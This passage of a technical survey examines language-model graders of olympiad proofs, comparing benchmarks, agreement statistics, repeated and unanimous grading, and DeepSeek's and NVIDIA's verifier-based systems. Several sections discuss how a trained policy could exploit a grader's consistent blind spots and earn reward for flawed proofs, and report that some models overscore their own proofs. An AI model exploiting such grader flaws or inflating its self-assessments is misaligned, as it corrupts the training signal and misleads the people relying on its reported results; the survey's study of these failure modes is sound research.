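| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the last | 98.3% |

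The first two results would have earned gold medals. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Shao and colleagues report that when the model did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real errors in its proof. This is the paper's most direct sign of honest self-assessment, but it covers only a few problems, and the paper gives no count.

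DeepSeek's experts also graded its model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model scored 99.0% on the basic problems and 61.9% on the advanced ones. The version of Google's Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO scored 89.0% and 65.7%. Different experts graded the two systems, although they used the same guidelines, so the difference of about four points on the advanced problems may mean little.

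These results are much stronger evidence than the comparison on 91 in-house problems, where DeepSeek's verifier was the judge. In that test, DeepSeek's model scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics without refinement. But of the three models, only DeepSeek's was trained to satisfy this kind of verifier, so the comparison probably favours it, by an unknown amount.

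Although experts graded the competition results, some doubt remains about them because the training problems came from a public collection of contests, and the paper does not say whether the researchers removed the test competitions from it. The IMO result is the least exposed to this problem because that contest took place only a few months before the paper appeared.

### The same search with a smaller model

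Two later models reused DeepSeek's methods. The first was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a general-purpose model whose training used techniques from DeepSeekMath-V2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and 102 out of 126 on the 2025 CMO.

The second was NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It learned to write and check proofs by imitating DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA used to generate about 410,000 proofs and 400,000 verifications for 98,000 proof problems they had collected. They later used reinforcement learning to train skills such as following instructions and writing code, but they list no stage that rewarded proofs. The model therefore acquired its proof skills without the self-grading reward, though DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's own training had drawn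 on DeepSeekMath-V2's methods.

The researchers used DeepSeek's search but began with 128 proofs instead of 64, kept the best 32 for refinement, and ran at most 8 rounds. With this search the small model also scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO. One of the paper's authors, a 2015 IMO gold medalist, graded the solutions except the one to problem 2, a long coordinate calculation that would have been hard for a person to check. A language model graded that one with a marking scheme and gave it the full 7 points. The human grader found some of the other proofs longer than necessary, and a few still contained traces of the model's working.

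On IMO-ProofBench, the model scored 92.5% on the basic problems. On the advanced problems, refinement raised its score from 40.7% in the first round of the search to 53.4% by the fifth.

For these results, the grader was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the same model that had written the training examples, so the trained model may have learned errors that the grader cannot detect. To check the grader, Yang and colleagues had it score DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of the advanced problems, which human experts had given 61.9%. The average of 64 gradings was 73.8%, much higher than the experts' score. The researchers then changed the rule so that a proof gets 0 if any of the 64 gradings is 0, which lowered the total to 57.7%. The new rule comes closer to the experts' score, but the researchers chose it after seeing the experts' scores and checked it on only one model's proofs, so it may be less accurate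 for another model.

### Does the self-grading term help?

DeepSeek's results do not show how much the self-grading term contributed. Shao and colleagues report no run without it and do not compare the accuracy of the policy's self-grades before and after training with it. The policy also started from the verifier, so it already had some skill in checking proofs. The self-grading reward may have taught it to use that skill on its own work, or may mainly have kept it from losing the skill while it learned to write proofs.

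*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own solutions to problems with known answers made it better at solving problems, and that combining this with ordinary training improved it further. The labels came from reference answers, so the model could not earn a reward by agreeing with a grader that had missed an error. The benefit may be smaller for proofs, where the labels come from a fallible verifier.

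The self-grading term is also not necessary for a strong result. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO with a reward much like DeepSeek's but without that term. To measure the term's effect, researchers would have to train two copies of the same policy, one with it and one without, and have experts grade both the proofs and the self-assessments.

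## How closely graders agree with human experts

Researchers test a proof grader on proofs that experts have already scored. The result depends on the measure of agreement and on the share of proofs that are correct, so a grader that agrees with experts 90% of the time may be excellent or almost useless as a source of rewards.

### Measures of agreement

For scores out of 7, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's score and the expert's. If an expert gives three proofs 7, 3 and 0 and the grader gives them 6, 3 and 2, the errors are 1, 0 and 2 points, and the mean is 1. The bias is the average of the grader's score minus the expert's. Here it is (−1 + 0 + 2)/3, or about +0.33, so the grader scores slightly higher than the expert on average.

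For pass-or-fail verdicts, researchers report the false acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed proofs that the grader passes, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct proofs that it fails. Raw agreement is the share of all proofs on which the grader and the expert give the same verdict.

Raw agreement is misleading when most proofs are flawed. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested graders on ProofBench and counted an expert score of 6 or 7 as a pass. Only 94 of the 435 proofs passed, so a program that fails every proof without reading it agrees with the experts on the other 341, a raw agreement of 0.784.

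Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what the two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own overall pass rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the program that fails everything, because its observed and expected agreement are both 0.784. The three language models that Grayzel tested on ProofBench had raw agreements of 0.88 to 0.90, not far above the program's, but their kappas were between 0.61 and 0.73.

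Weighted kappa suits scores out of 7. It usually weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so giving a 7 to a proof that deserves 0 counts 49 times as much as giving it a 1.

### When most proofs are wrong

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones. In a set of 100 correct and 900 flawed proofs, it accepts 90 of each, so half of the proofs it accepts are flawed. The table shows the same grader on easier and harder sets of 1,000 proofs.

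| Correct proofs in the set | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed share of accepted proofs | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% | 90% | 0.14 |

Raw agreement and balanced accuracy are both 90% in every row, but on the hardest set more than nine in ten of the rewarded proofs are flawed.

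Training often happens in the lower rows, where few proofs are correct, because a policy learns little from problems it already solves. If only 10% of proofs are correct, 47% of the proofs this grader accepts would be flawed even if it accepted every correct one. For 90% of the accepted proofs to be correct, its false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1%. On hard problems, the false acceptance rate therefore matters much more than the false rejection rate.

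### What ProofGrader's accuracy depends on

ProofBench has 145 competition problems, with marking schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three proofs of each problem, by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five people with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam graded the proofs. For the 41% of proofs graded by more than one person, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Most of the proofs were poor, with a mean score of 2.38 and a median of 1, so a grader that gave every proof 0 would have a mean absolute error of 2.38.

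Ma and colleagues used the set to measure how much each part of a grader contributes. The table gives the mean absolute error of six models, broken down by what they were given besides the problem and the proof.

| Grading model | Nothing else | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
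| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without a marking scheme or reference solution, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had larger errors than a grader that gives every proof 0. The marking scheme reduced every model's error by more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme helped only o3 and made the other five models worse, some slightly and some clearly.

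In Ma and colleagues' results, a good marking scheme seems to matter at least as much as the choice between strong models. Given a scheme, the five reasoning models (all except GPT-4o) have errors within 0.3 points of one another, while the scheme alone cuts DeepSeek-R1's error by more than 1.5 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the material it receives, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest.

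Without a grading scheme or a reference solution, o3 had trouble judging how much progress a proof had made. It overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It scored proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points an average of 0.8 points lower than it did when it had both documents. Both shifts narrow the difference in score between bad and good proofs, which training relies on.

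The final version, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and takes the median of five independent gradings. Taking the median lowered the error to 0.926, from an average of 0.981 for the single gradings. ProofGrader was within one point of the experts on 77.7% of proofs, about ten percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another.

More elaborate procedures did not reliably help. When o3 had to give a verdict and list the proof's errors before assigning a score, its grading error rose to 1.07. The same procedure lowered o4-mini's grading error from 1.37 to 1.25.

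Some models also scored their own proofs too high, Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 0.99. o3 scored its own proofs 0.37 points too low, but all three models were least accurate when grading their own proofs.

### Choosing among 16 proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested whether graders could pick the best of several proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. Choosing the proof that experts scored highest for each problem would give an average of 4.62 points out of 7. The proofs that ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14. Those chosen by a naive binary grader, in which o3 was asked only whether each proof is correct, averaged 2.48. ProofGrader thus closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and always choosing the best proof.

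The researchers attribute the binary grader's poor result to its coarse scale, which cannot rank proofs within the passing or failing group. In one example, the binary grader failed a solution to an IMO problem that both the experts and the grader with the finer scale gave 6 points. But the binary grader also lacked a marking scheme, and graders with the full scale did much worse without one, so the comparison overstates the benefit of the finer scale alone.

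A grader can also choose among proofs by comparing them in pairs. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs for each hard competition problem. Judging each proof separately raised the share of correct choices from 26% to 36%, and comparing pairs raised it to 47%. But in Ma and colleagues' experiment, ProofGrader, which scores each proof separately using a marking scheme, beat both kinds of pairwise tournament they tried. The marking scheme probably gives separate scores a common standard they would otherwise lack.

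### The Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus (Dekoninck et al., June 2025) gave encouraging early evidence about pass-or-fail graders. Human judges labelled 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems and found 43% of the proofs correct. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time.

The researchers tested language models on 292 of these proofs, 36% of which were correct, so a grader that failed every proof would be right 64% of the time. In a single grading, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 85.4% of the time, o3 83.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%, and GPT-4.1 61.4%, which is below that 64% baseline. GPT-5, which the researchers added in a later revision, reached 89.3%.

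The paper describes the best models as human-level judges. They are at human level on raw agreement, but the paper's main comparison does not separate false acceptances from false rejections, and accuracy varied with the type of problem. On 560 proofs of undergraduate Putnam problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 70.9%, while o4-mini's stayed at 83.8%.

Human labels can also improve a small grader. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,733 labelled proofs, using GRPO with the human verdict as the reward. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8% on proofs like those it had trained on, but only from 72.1% to 75.0% on the Putnam proofs.

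Showing the models a reference solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, too little to be statistically significant. On ProofBench, a reference solution alone cut o3's error from 1.68 to 1.33. These results would be compatible if a reference solution mainly helps a grader judge how complete a partial proof is, which matters for a score out of 7 but hardly affects a pass-or-fail verdict.

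### Small and large models as graders

A training run needs so many gradings that the price of the grader matters. Two studies from 2026 tested whether small open models could replace the largest commercial ones. Both used IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 1,000 proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems, with an expert's score out of 7 for each proof.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., April 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders with two sizes each of the open models GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5. The graders had no reference solution or marking scheme. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench and two other human-graded sets. Where the proofs had scores, only a 7 counted as correct.

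Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were less accurate mostly because they accepted more flawed proofs. On average, their false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than that of the large models, while false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. Some of the false acceptances, for large and small models alike, may be proofs with a tiny slip and a score of 6. The small models were also less consistent. When each model graded the same proof three times, the share of proofs with matching verdicts was up to 25 points lower for the small models than for the large ones.

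In August, Grayzel gave the graders a reference solution but no marking scheme, and found no such gap. He first compared five models on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, counting a 6 or a 7 as a pass. GPT-OSS-120B had a kappa of 0.72 in its best run of four, compared with 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 0.65 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-OSS-120B's average raw agreement over the four runs was 85.1%, almost the same as Claude's 85.5%. Grading the 200 proofs cost 32 cents with GPT-OSS-120B and more than 32 dollars with Claude Opus 4.7.

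Grayzel suggests that a small model has less to work out for itself when it is given a reference solution. That is plausible, but Dekoninck and colleagues saw little benefit from reference solutions on the same kind of task. The two studies used different prompts, different pass marks and mostly different small models, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

### Trading one error for the other

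Grayzel then ran the three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs, of which experts had passed 341 and failed 659. The table also includes two ways of combining the three verdicts. The counts were calculated from the rates he reports.

| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 | 80.1% | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 | 84.2% | 0.67 |
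| At least two of the three pass it | 107 | 30 | 86.3% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 87.3% | 0.72 |
| All three pass it | 45 | 76 | 87.9% | 0.73 |

The graders lower in the table accept fewer flawed proofs but generally reject more correct ones. The last three rows have almost equal kappas, but a majority vote accepts more than twice as many flawed proofs as a unanimous vote.

This difference grows on harder problems. If only 10% of proofs were correct and the error rates stayed the same, about 62% of the proofs that the majority accepted would be flawed, compared with about 44% for the unanimous rule. The unanimous rule would give better rewards, but a policy would still learn from many flawed proofs.

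The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts, including a strict one by Mahdavi and colleagues that has the grader work through the proof step by step. The strict prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it made them reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27%. Naik and colleagues suspect that a grader checking one step at a time can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. A grader that rejects nearly everything also gives GRPO few differences in reward to learn from.

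### Proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People had deliberately made the solutions deceptive, so they look sound but contain subtle errors, such as using a lemma without justification. Two experts who graded them independently gave the same score 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76.

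The study covers 20 models, 14 of which are in its main comparison on these solutions. When given both a reference solution and a marking scheme, no model reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, a threshold the researchers took from guidelines on automated scoring in education. Given neither, the best model reached only 0.53.

A few small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed more closely with the experts without the documents. When given the reference solution, they often could not follow it and invented content instead. This fits the results on ProofBench, where most models that already had a marking scheme became less accurate when given extra material.

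The researchers examined four models more closely. The table compares two grading methods, both of which use a reference solution and a marking scheme. In the first, the model graded each solution 16 times with a prompt from ProofGrader, and the researchers used the most common score. In the second, the researchers' own MABGrader, the model writes an argument for each score from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are. A bandit algorithm, a standard way of dividing a limited number of trials among several options, selects which argument the model rates next.

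| Model | Weighted kappa, ProofGrader's prompt | Bias | Weighted kappa, MABGrader | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | +1.33 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | +1.89 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | +2.21 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

With ProofGrader's prompt, three of the four models overscored the flawed solutions by 1.3 to 2.2 points, even though they had a correct proof to compare each one with. On ProofBench, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro overscored by only 0.63 points with the same two documents. The most likely reason is that many ProofBench proofs fail in obvious ways, while these solutions are sound except for a planted error.

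The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was too strict here, as it had been in Grayzel's tests, and agreed best with the experts. The set was made up of flawed solutions, which favours a strict grader, so the result doesn't show that the model would also recognise correct ones.

MABGrader greatly reduced over-scoring, but it needs both documents, and large errors remained. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was still almost 2 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

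Ospanov and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a larger set of deceptive proofs. Experts who checked 50 of them mostly agreed with the intended scores (weighted kappa 0.78). The models graded these proofs somewhat more accurately than the human-written ones, with weighted kappas about 0.07 higher. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the synthetic proofs raised its weighted kappa on such proofs from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without them. The model seems to have learned to apply a marking scheme much more than to find errors unaided.

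With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little. Errors that people plant may also differ from those a policy makes in training. Still, an improving policy will tend to write proofs that are mostly right, and these results come closest to showing how graders handle such proofs.

### The errors that graders miss

Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and only 114 of them included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of these came from o3.

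Naik and colleagues read flawed proofs that graders had accepted and found two common patterns in all the models. In one, the grader repeats the faulty step word for word and approves it. In an example with GPT-OSS-120B, the proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the grader did the same. In the other pattern, the grader fills a gap in the proof with its own argument and doesn't report the gap.

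The second mistake is easy to make. The earlier attempt to prove that 6 divides n³ − n checked four values and then claimed that n³ − n is always a multiple of 3. A grader that can supply the standard argument, that one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, may do so without detecting that the proof omits it. Models that are better at mathematics can fill more gaps of this kind.

The small models could find most of these errors with the right instructions. Naik and colleagues used an automated search to develop 12 prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, each for a different kind of fault. One tells the grader to repair the proof and fail it if it needs real repairs, so the grader's tendency to fill gaps helps expose errors. With all 12 prompts together, the grader found the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt. But the search had used the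 same 140 proofs, another language model had identified their errors, and with some of the prompts the grader also failed more than a third of correct proofs.

Grading with a marking scheme can introduce its own errors. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's scores were far from the experts'. The scores were too high about as often as they were too low. ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that mirrored the structure of the scheme or used advanced methods, even when the central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as small gaps in justification, such as replacing the problem with a simpler one that did not imply it. When it was too harsh, it had often deducted points twice for one flaw or required justification for a trivial step.

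Some disagreements come from the scoring scale or from grading conventions rather than from errors the graders missed. Of the 45 flawed proofs that all three of Grayzel's graders accepted, experts had given 32 a score of 4 or 5. His graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round these scores up to a pass or down to almost nothing. He also had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier scores, and it agreed with the experts on 22 and with the graders on 18. Its decision often depended on a convention, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proof. Whatever the cause, a policy trained on these graders would still get nearly full marks for a proof worth 4.

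### From agreement to rewards

A grader that agrees better with experts on average will not necessarily produce a better policy. GRPO depends on how a grader ranks attempts at the same problem, while mean absolute error measures how far its scores are from the experts' scores. Ma and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when the grader puts the proofs of a problem in the same order as the experts. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, GPT-4o's mean absolute error was more than twice o3's (2.20 compared with 0.96), but their values of tau were nearly equal at 0.48 and 0.50. GPT-4o gave far too many points to everything, which would have little effect on GRPO. These correlations are rough because there were only three proofs per problem.

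Results on one set of proofs may also not carry over to another. Of Grayzel's three cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest kappa on IMO-GradingBench and the lowest on ProofBench, while Gemma-4-31B went from last to first. Training changes the proofs more than switching between two olympiad benchmarks does, because the policy keeps adapting to what the grader rewards.

Average agreement also doesn't show how a grader's mistakes are distributed. Two graders could each accept 10% of the flawed proofs in a test set, one by making mistakes at random and the other by accepting every flawed proof that rests on an invented theorem and rejecting the rest. Only the second reliably rewards a particular flaw. If training makes invented theorems more common, until half of the policy's flawed proofs contain one, the second grader's false acceptance rate rises to 50% on the policy's proofs but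 stays at 10% on the original test set.

A grader that always gives the same verdict on a proof is not necessarily safer, because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake more easily than an occasional one. Naik and colleagues found that large models were more consistent than small ones, which helps when their verdicts are right.

None of these studies trained proof-writing models with different graders and compared the resulting proofs. Ma and colleagues point out that QED-Nano used their style of grading as its reward, but that project trained with only one grader, so its results can't show whether a grader with a smaller error would have produced a better model.

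## What repeated grading catches and what it misses

A language model can give different verdicts on the same proof, so a grader that misses an error once may find it on another reading. Repeated grading catches many of the errors that a grader misses occasionally, but not those it misses every time. Some ways of combining the verdicts make the result worse.

### Ways to combine verdicts

Researchers can average the scores from repeated grading, take a majority vote, or use the lowest score. With pass-or-fail verdicts, using the lowest score means that a proof passes only if every check passes it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*.

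The table shows how often a proof passes if the checks are independent.

| Proof | One check | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and each check passes it 97% of the time | 97% | almost 100% | 86% |
| Flawed, and each check misses the error 30% of the time | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Flawed, and each check misses the error 70% of the time | 70% | 84% | 17% |

Majority voting strengthens whichever verdict is more common, so it helps when most checks find the error and hurts when most miss it. When Huang and colleagues tested 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, extra checks hardly changed the accuracy of majority voting but steadily improved that of unanimity.

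Requiring every check to pass also rejects more correct proofs as the number of checks grows. With 16 independent checks, the flawed proof in the second row would pass about four times in a billion, but the correct proof would pass only 61% of the time. With 64 checks, the number DeepSeek used in its search, the correct proof would pass 14% of the time.

Averaging the checks preserves more information for training than requiring all of them to pass. A correct proof that passes 15 of 16 checks gets a reward of 0.94 under averaging and 0 under unanimity. But averaging also rewards flawed proofs whose errors are hard to find. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are flawed, and one passes 5 of its 16 checks while the others pass none. Their mean rewards are 0.31, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the first attempt an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it were the only correct proof. Under unanimity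 all four get 0, so their advantages are also 0 and they don't change the policy.

### Errors that every check misses

These calculations assume that the checks err independently. Suppose instead that the grader never notices the errors in 10% of flawed proofs, and that each check has a 30% chance of missing the errors in any of the others.

| Checks, all of which must pass | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted |
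|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 97% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 89% |
| 16 | 10.0% | 61% |
| 64 | 10.0% | 14% |

False acceptance can never fall below 10%. After the first few checks, further ones do little except reject correct proofs.

Different models also tend to miss the same errors. Grayzel's three graders all accepted 45 of 659 flawed proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted only about 3, given their individual error rates. Part of the overlap may come from their shared scale, which had no scores between 1 and 6 for partly correct proofs.

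Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

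The task is much simpler than grading a proof, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, which can be debatable. So the figure of about two votes may not apply to proofs, but the formula shows why agreement among many graders can be weak evidence.

Mahdavi and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs by GPT-OSS-120B of the two hardest problems they chose from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 passed seven of the proofs, all of which contained critical errors. Neither a majority vote over five gradings nor a reference solution fixed this, even though GPT-5 was much stronger than the model that wrote the proofs.

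### Prompts, training and selection

In the same paper, from November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues studied how much extra computation can help a grader. They first compared three prompts on 204 proofs, most of them flawed, from 2025 competitions, using a majority vote over five gradings of each proof. The general prompt calls for a review of each step. The second, from the Open Proof Corpus, has the grader pass a proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The strict prompt requires a rigorous justification of every step and forbids the grader from filling gaps.

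| Prompt | Qwen3-30B: accepted proofs that were correct | Qwen3-30B: correct proofs accepted | GPT-OSS-120B: accepted proofs that were correct | GPT-OSS-120B: correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.3% | 99.9% | 41.8% | 95.5% |
| Open Proof Corpus | 22.9% | 100.0% | 46.3% | 99.2% |
| Strict | 57.6% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 45.1% |

Even with voting, more than four in five of the proofs that Qwen3-30B accepted under the general prompt were flawed. The strict prompt made both models far more selective, but it also led GPT-OSS-120B to reject many correct proofs.

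The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning on human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus. With that corpus's prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0%, and the model still accepted 94.6% of correct proofs. Training with the strict prompt gave similar results, so the choice of prompt mattered much less afterwards.

To test whether training had made the model better at checking mathematics, Mahdavi and colleagues gave it solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer. After training, the model accepted 17% of these, down from 67%. Of all the solutions it accepted, 62.6% had the right answer, only slightly more than the 60.4% before training. They suspect that the model had mainly learned to recognise badly presented proofs, such as those with missing justifications.

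A grader can classify many proofs correctly using only superficial cues. The researchers wrote a rule that rejects any proof of a problem containing the word "triangle" and accepts other proofs only if they contain a line of three hyphens. It classified 65% of the Open Proof Corpus test proofs correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use such lines to separate sections. A grader that relies on cues like these will make the same mistakes each time it grades a proof.

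Dekoninck and colleagues found that comparing proofs in pairs worked better than grading them separately, and Ma and colleagues found the opposite. Mahdavi and colleagues also compared the two methods, using two models and data from both projects, and neither method was consistently better. One of the two datasets has only 29 problems, so a single problem changes the result by more than three percentage points.

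Averaging more gradings of each proof improved the choice of proof up to about 32 gradings and then stopped helping. Pooling the scores of several models usually did no better than using the best model alone. The most useful combination was a knockout tournament followed by repeated grading. Reducing 256 proofs to 16 takes 240 comparisons, and grading each remaining proof 32 times takes another 512 responses. Grading all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 responses. On one olympiad problem at the limit of GPT-OSS-120B's ability, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while a simpler baseline never did.

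At least one of several gradings often found the error even when most did not, so the researchers had the model compare the written gradings and choose the best one instead of counting votes. This raised the share of GPT-OSS-120B's accepted proofs that were correct from 46.3% to 54.5%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 99.2% to 91.2%. Comparing gradings also cannot help when none of them found the error.

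### NVIDIA's system at the 2026 IMO

The system that Moshkov and colleagues entered in the 2026 IMO used unanimity on a large scale. It combined NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with two specialists trained from it. One specialist learned by imitation from about 415,000 examples of writing, revising and checking proofs, and more than half of these were examples of checking.

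The other specialist was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that, by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's grading, Nemotron 3 Ultra had solved in one to three of four attempts. The reward followed DeepSeekMath-V2, but gave the proof score a weight of 1 and self-grading a weight of 0. Each training batch contained 128 problems with 16 attempts each.

In the competition, the system worked on each problem as follows:

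1. The three models write 384 proofs, using eight prompts that suggest different strategies.
2. The two specialists each grade every proof eight times, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 scores are 1.
3. If it accepts none, the models revise up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs using the graders' criticisms. This produces 192 new proofs, which the specialists grade in the same way. The search lasts at most eight rounds.
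4. Each of the three models can contribute one finalist. All three models grade every finalist 16 times on the seven-point scale, and the system submits the proof with the highest mean of these 48 scores.

The system used no reference solutions, formal prover or other tools. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. Four solutions earned full marks, and its solutions to Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each.

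The system's own verifier had estimated about 32 points. After the contest, the researchers had an independent jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the proofs, and it also gave about 32. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the excess, which came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, to a "shared blind spot" in grading by language models.

The four solved problems account for 28 points, so the models gave the other two proofs a combined score of about 4, while the official graders gave them 2. The searches for those two proofs were still running at the deadline, and neither proof had passed the panel. Every proof that the panel accepted unanimously in the contest was therefore correct, and the models' mistake was giving too much partial credit. Two extra points on two proofs are weak evidence of a blind spot, but a later test produced clearer examples.

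### Testing the panel

Moshkov and colleagues tested different panels on 300 proofs from a practice run on 30 problems. These included all 25 proofs that the competition panel had accepted and 275 others, many of them hard to judge. The same outside jury decided which proofs were correct. The jury used the lowest of its three scores, following a procedure from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform. If the first scores differed by more than two points, the jury's models graded again after reading one another's assessments.

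| Graders | Full scores required | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation specialist | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
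| All three models | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

Allowing up to two dissenting scores raised false acceptance from about 1% to 17%. Many flawed proofs in this set had therefore passed all but one or two gradings.

On its own, the imitation specialist accepted eight flawed proofs. The other specialist rejected six of these, and the original model rejected two. Adding the original model to the competition panel made the panel reject two more correct proofs but no more flawed ones. A panel therefore benefits most from adding a grader that is strict about different errors, and little from adding a lenient one.

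Two of the 25 accepted proofs did not get full marks from the jury. One got 6 because of a small formal slip. The other got 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. All 24 gradings had given both proofs full marks, so no voting rule could have separated them from the correct ones. The jury also consisted of language models, so it may have missed other errors, and the true rate of false acceptance may be higher.

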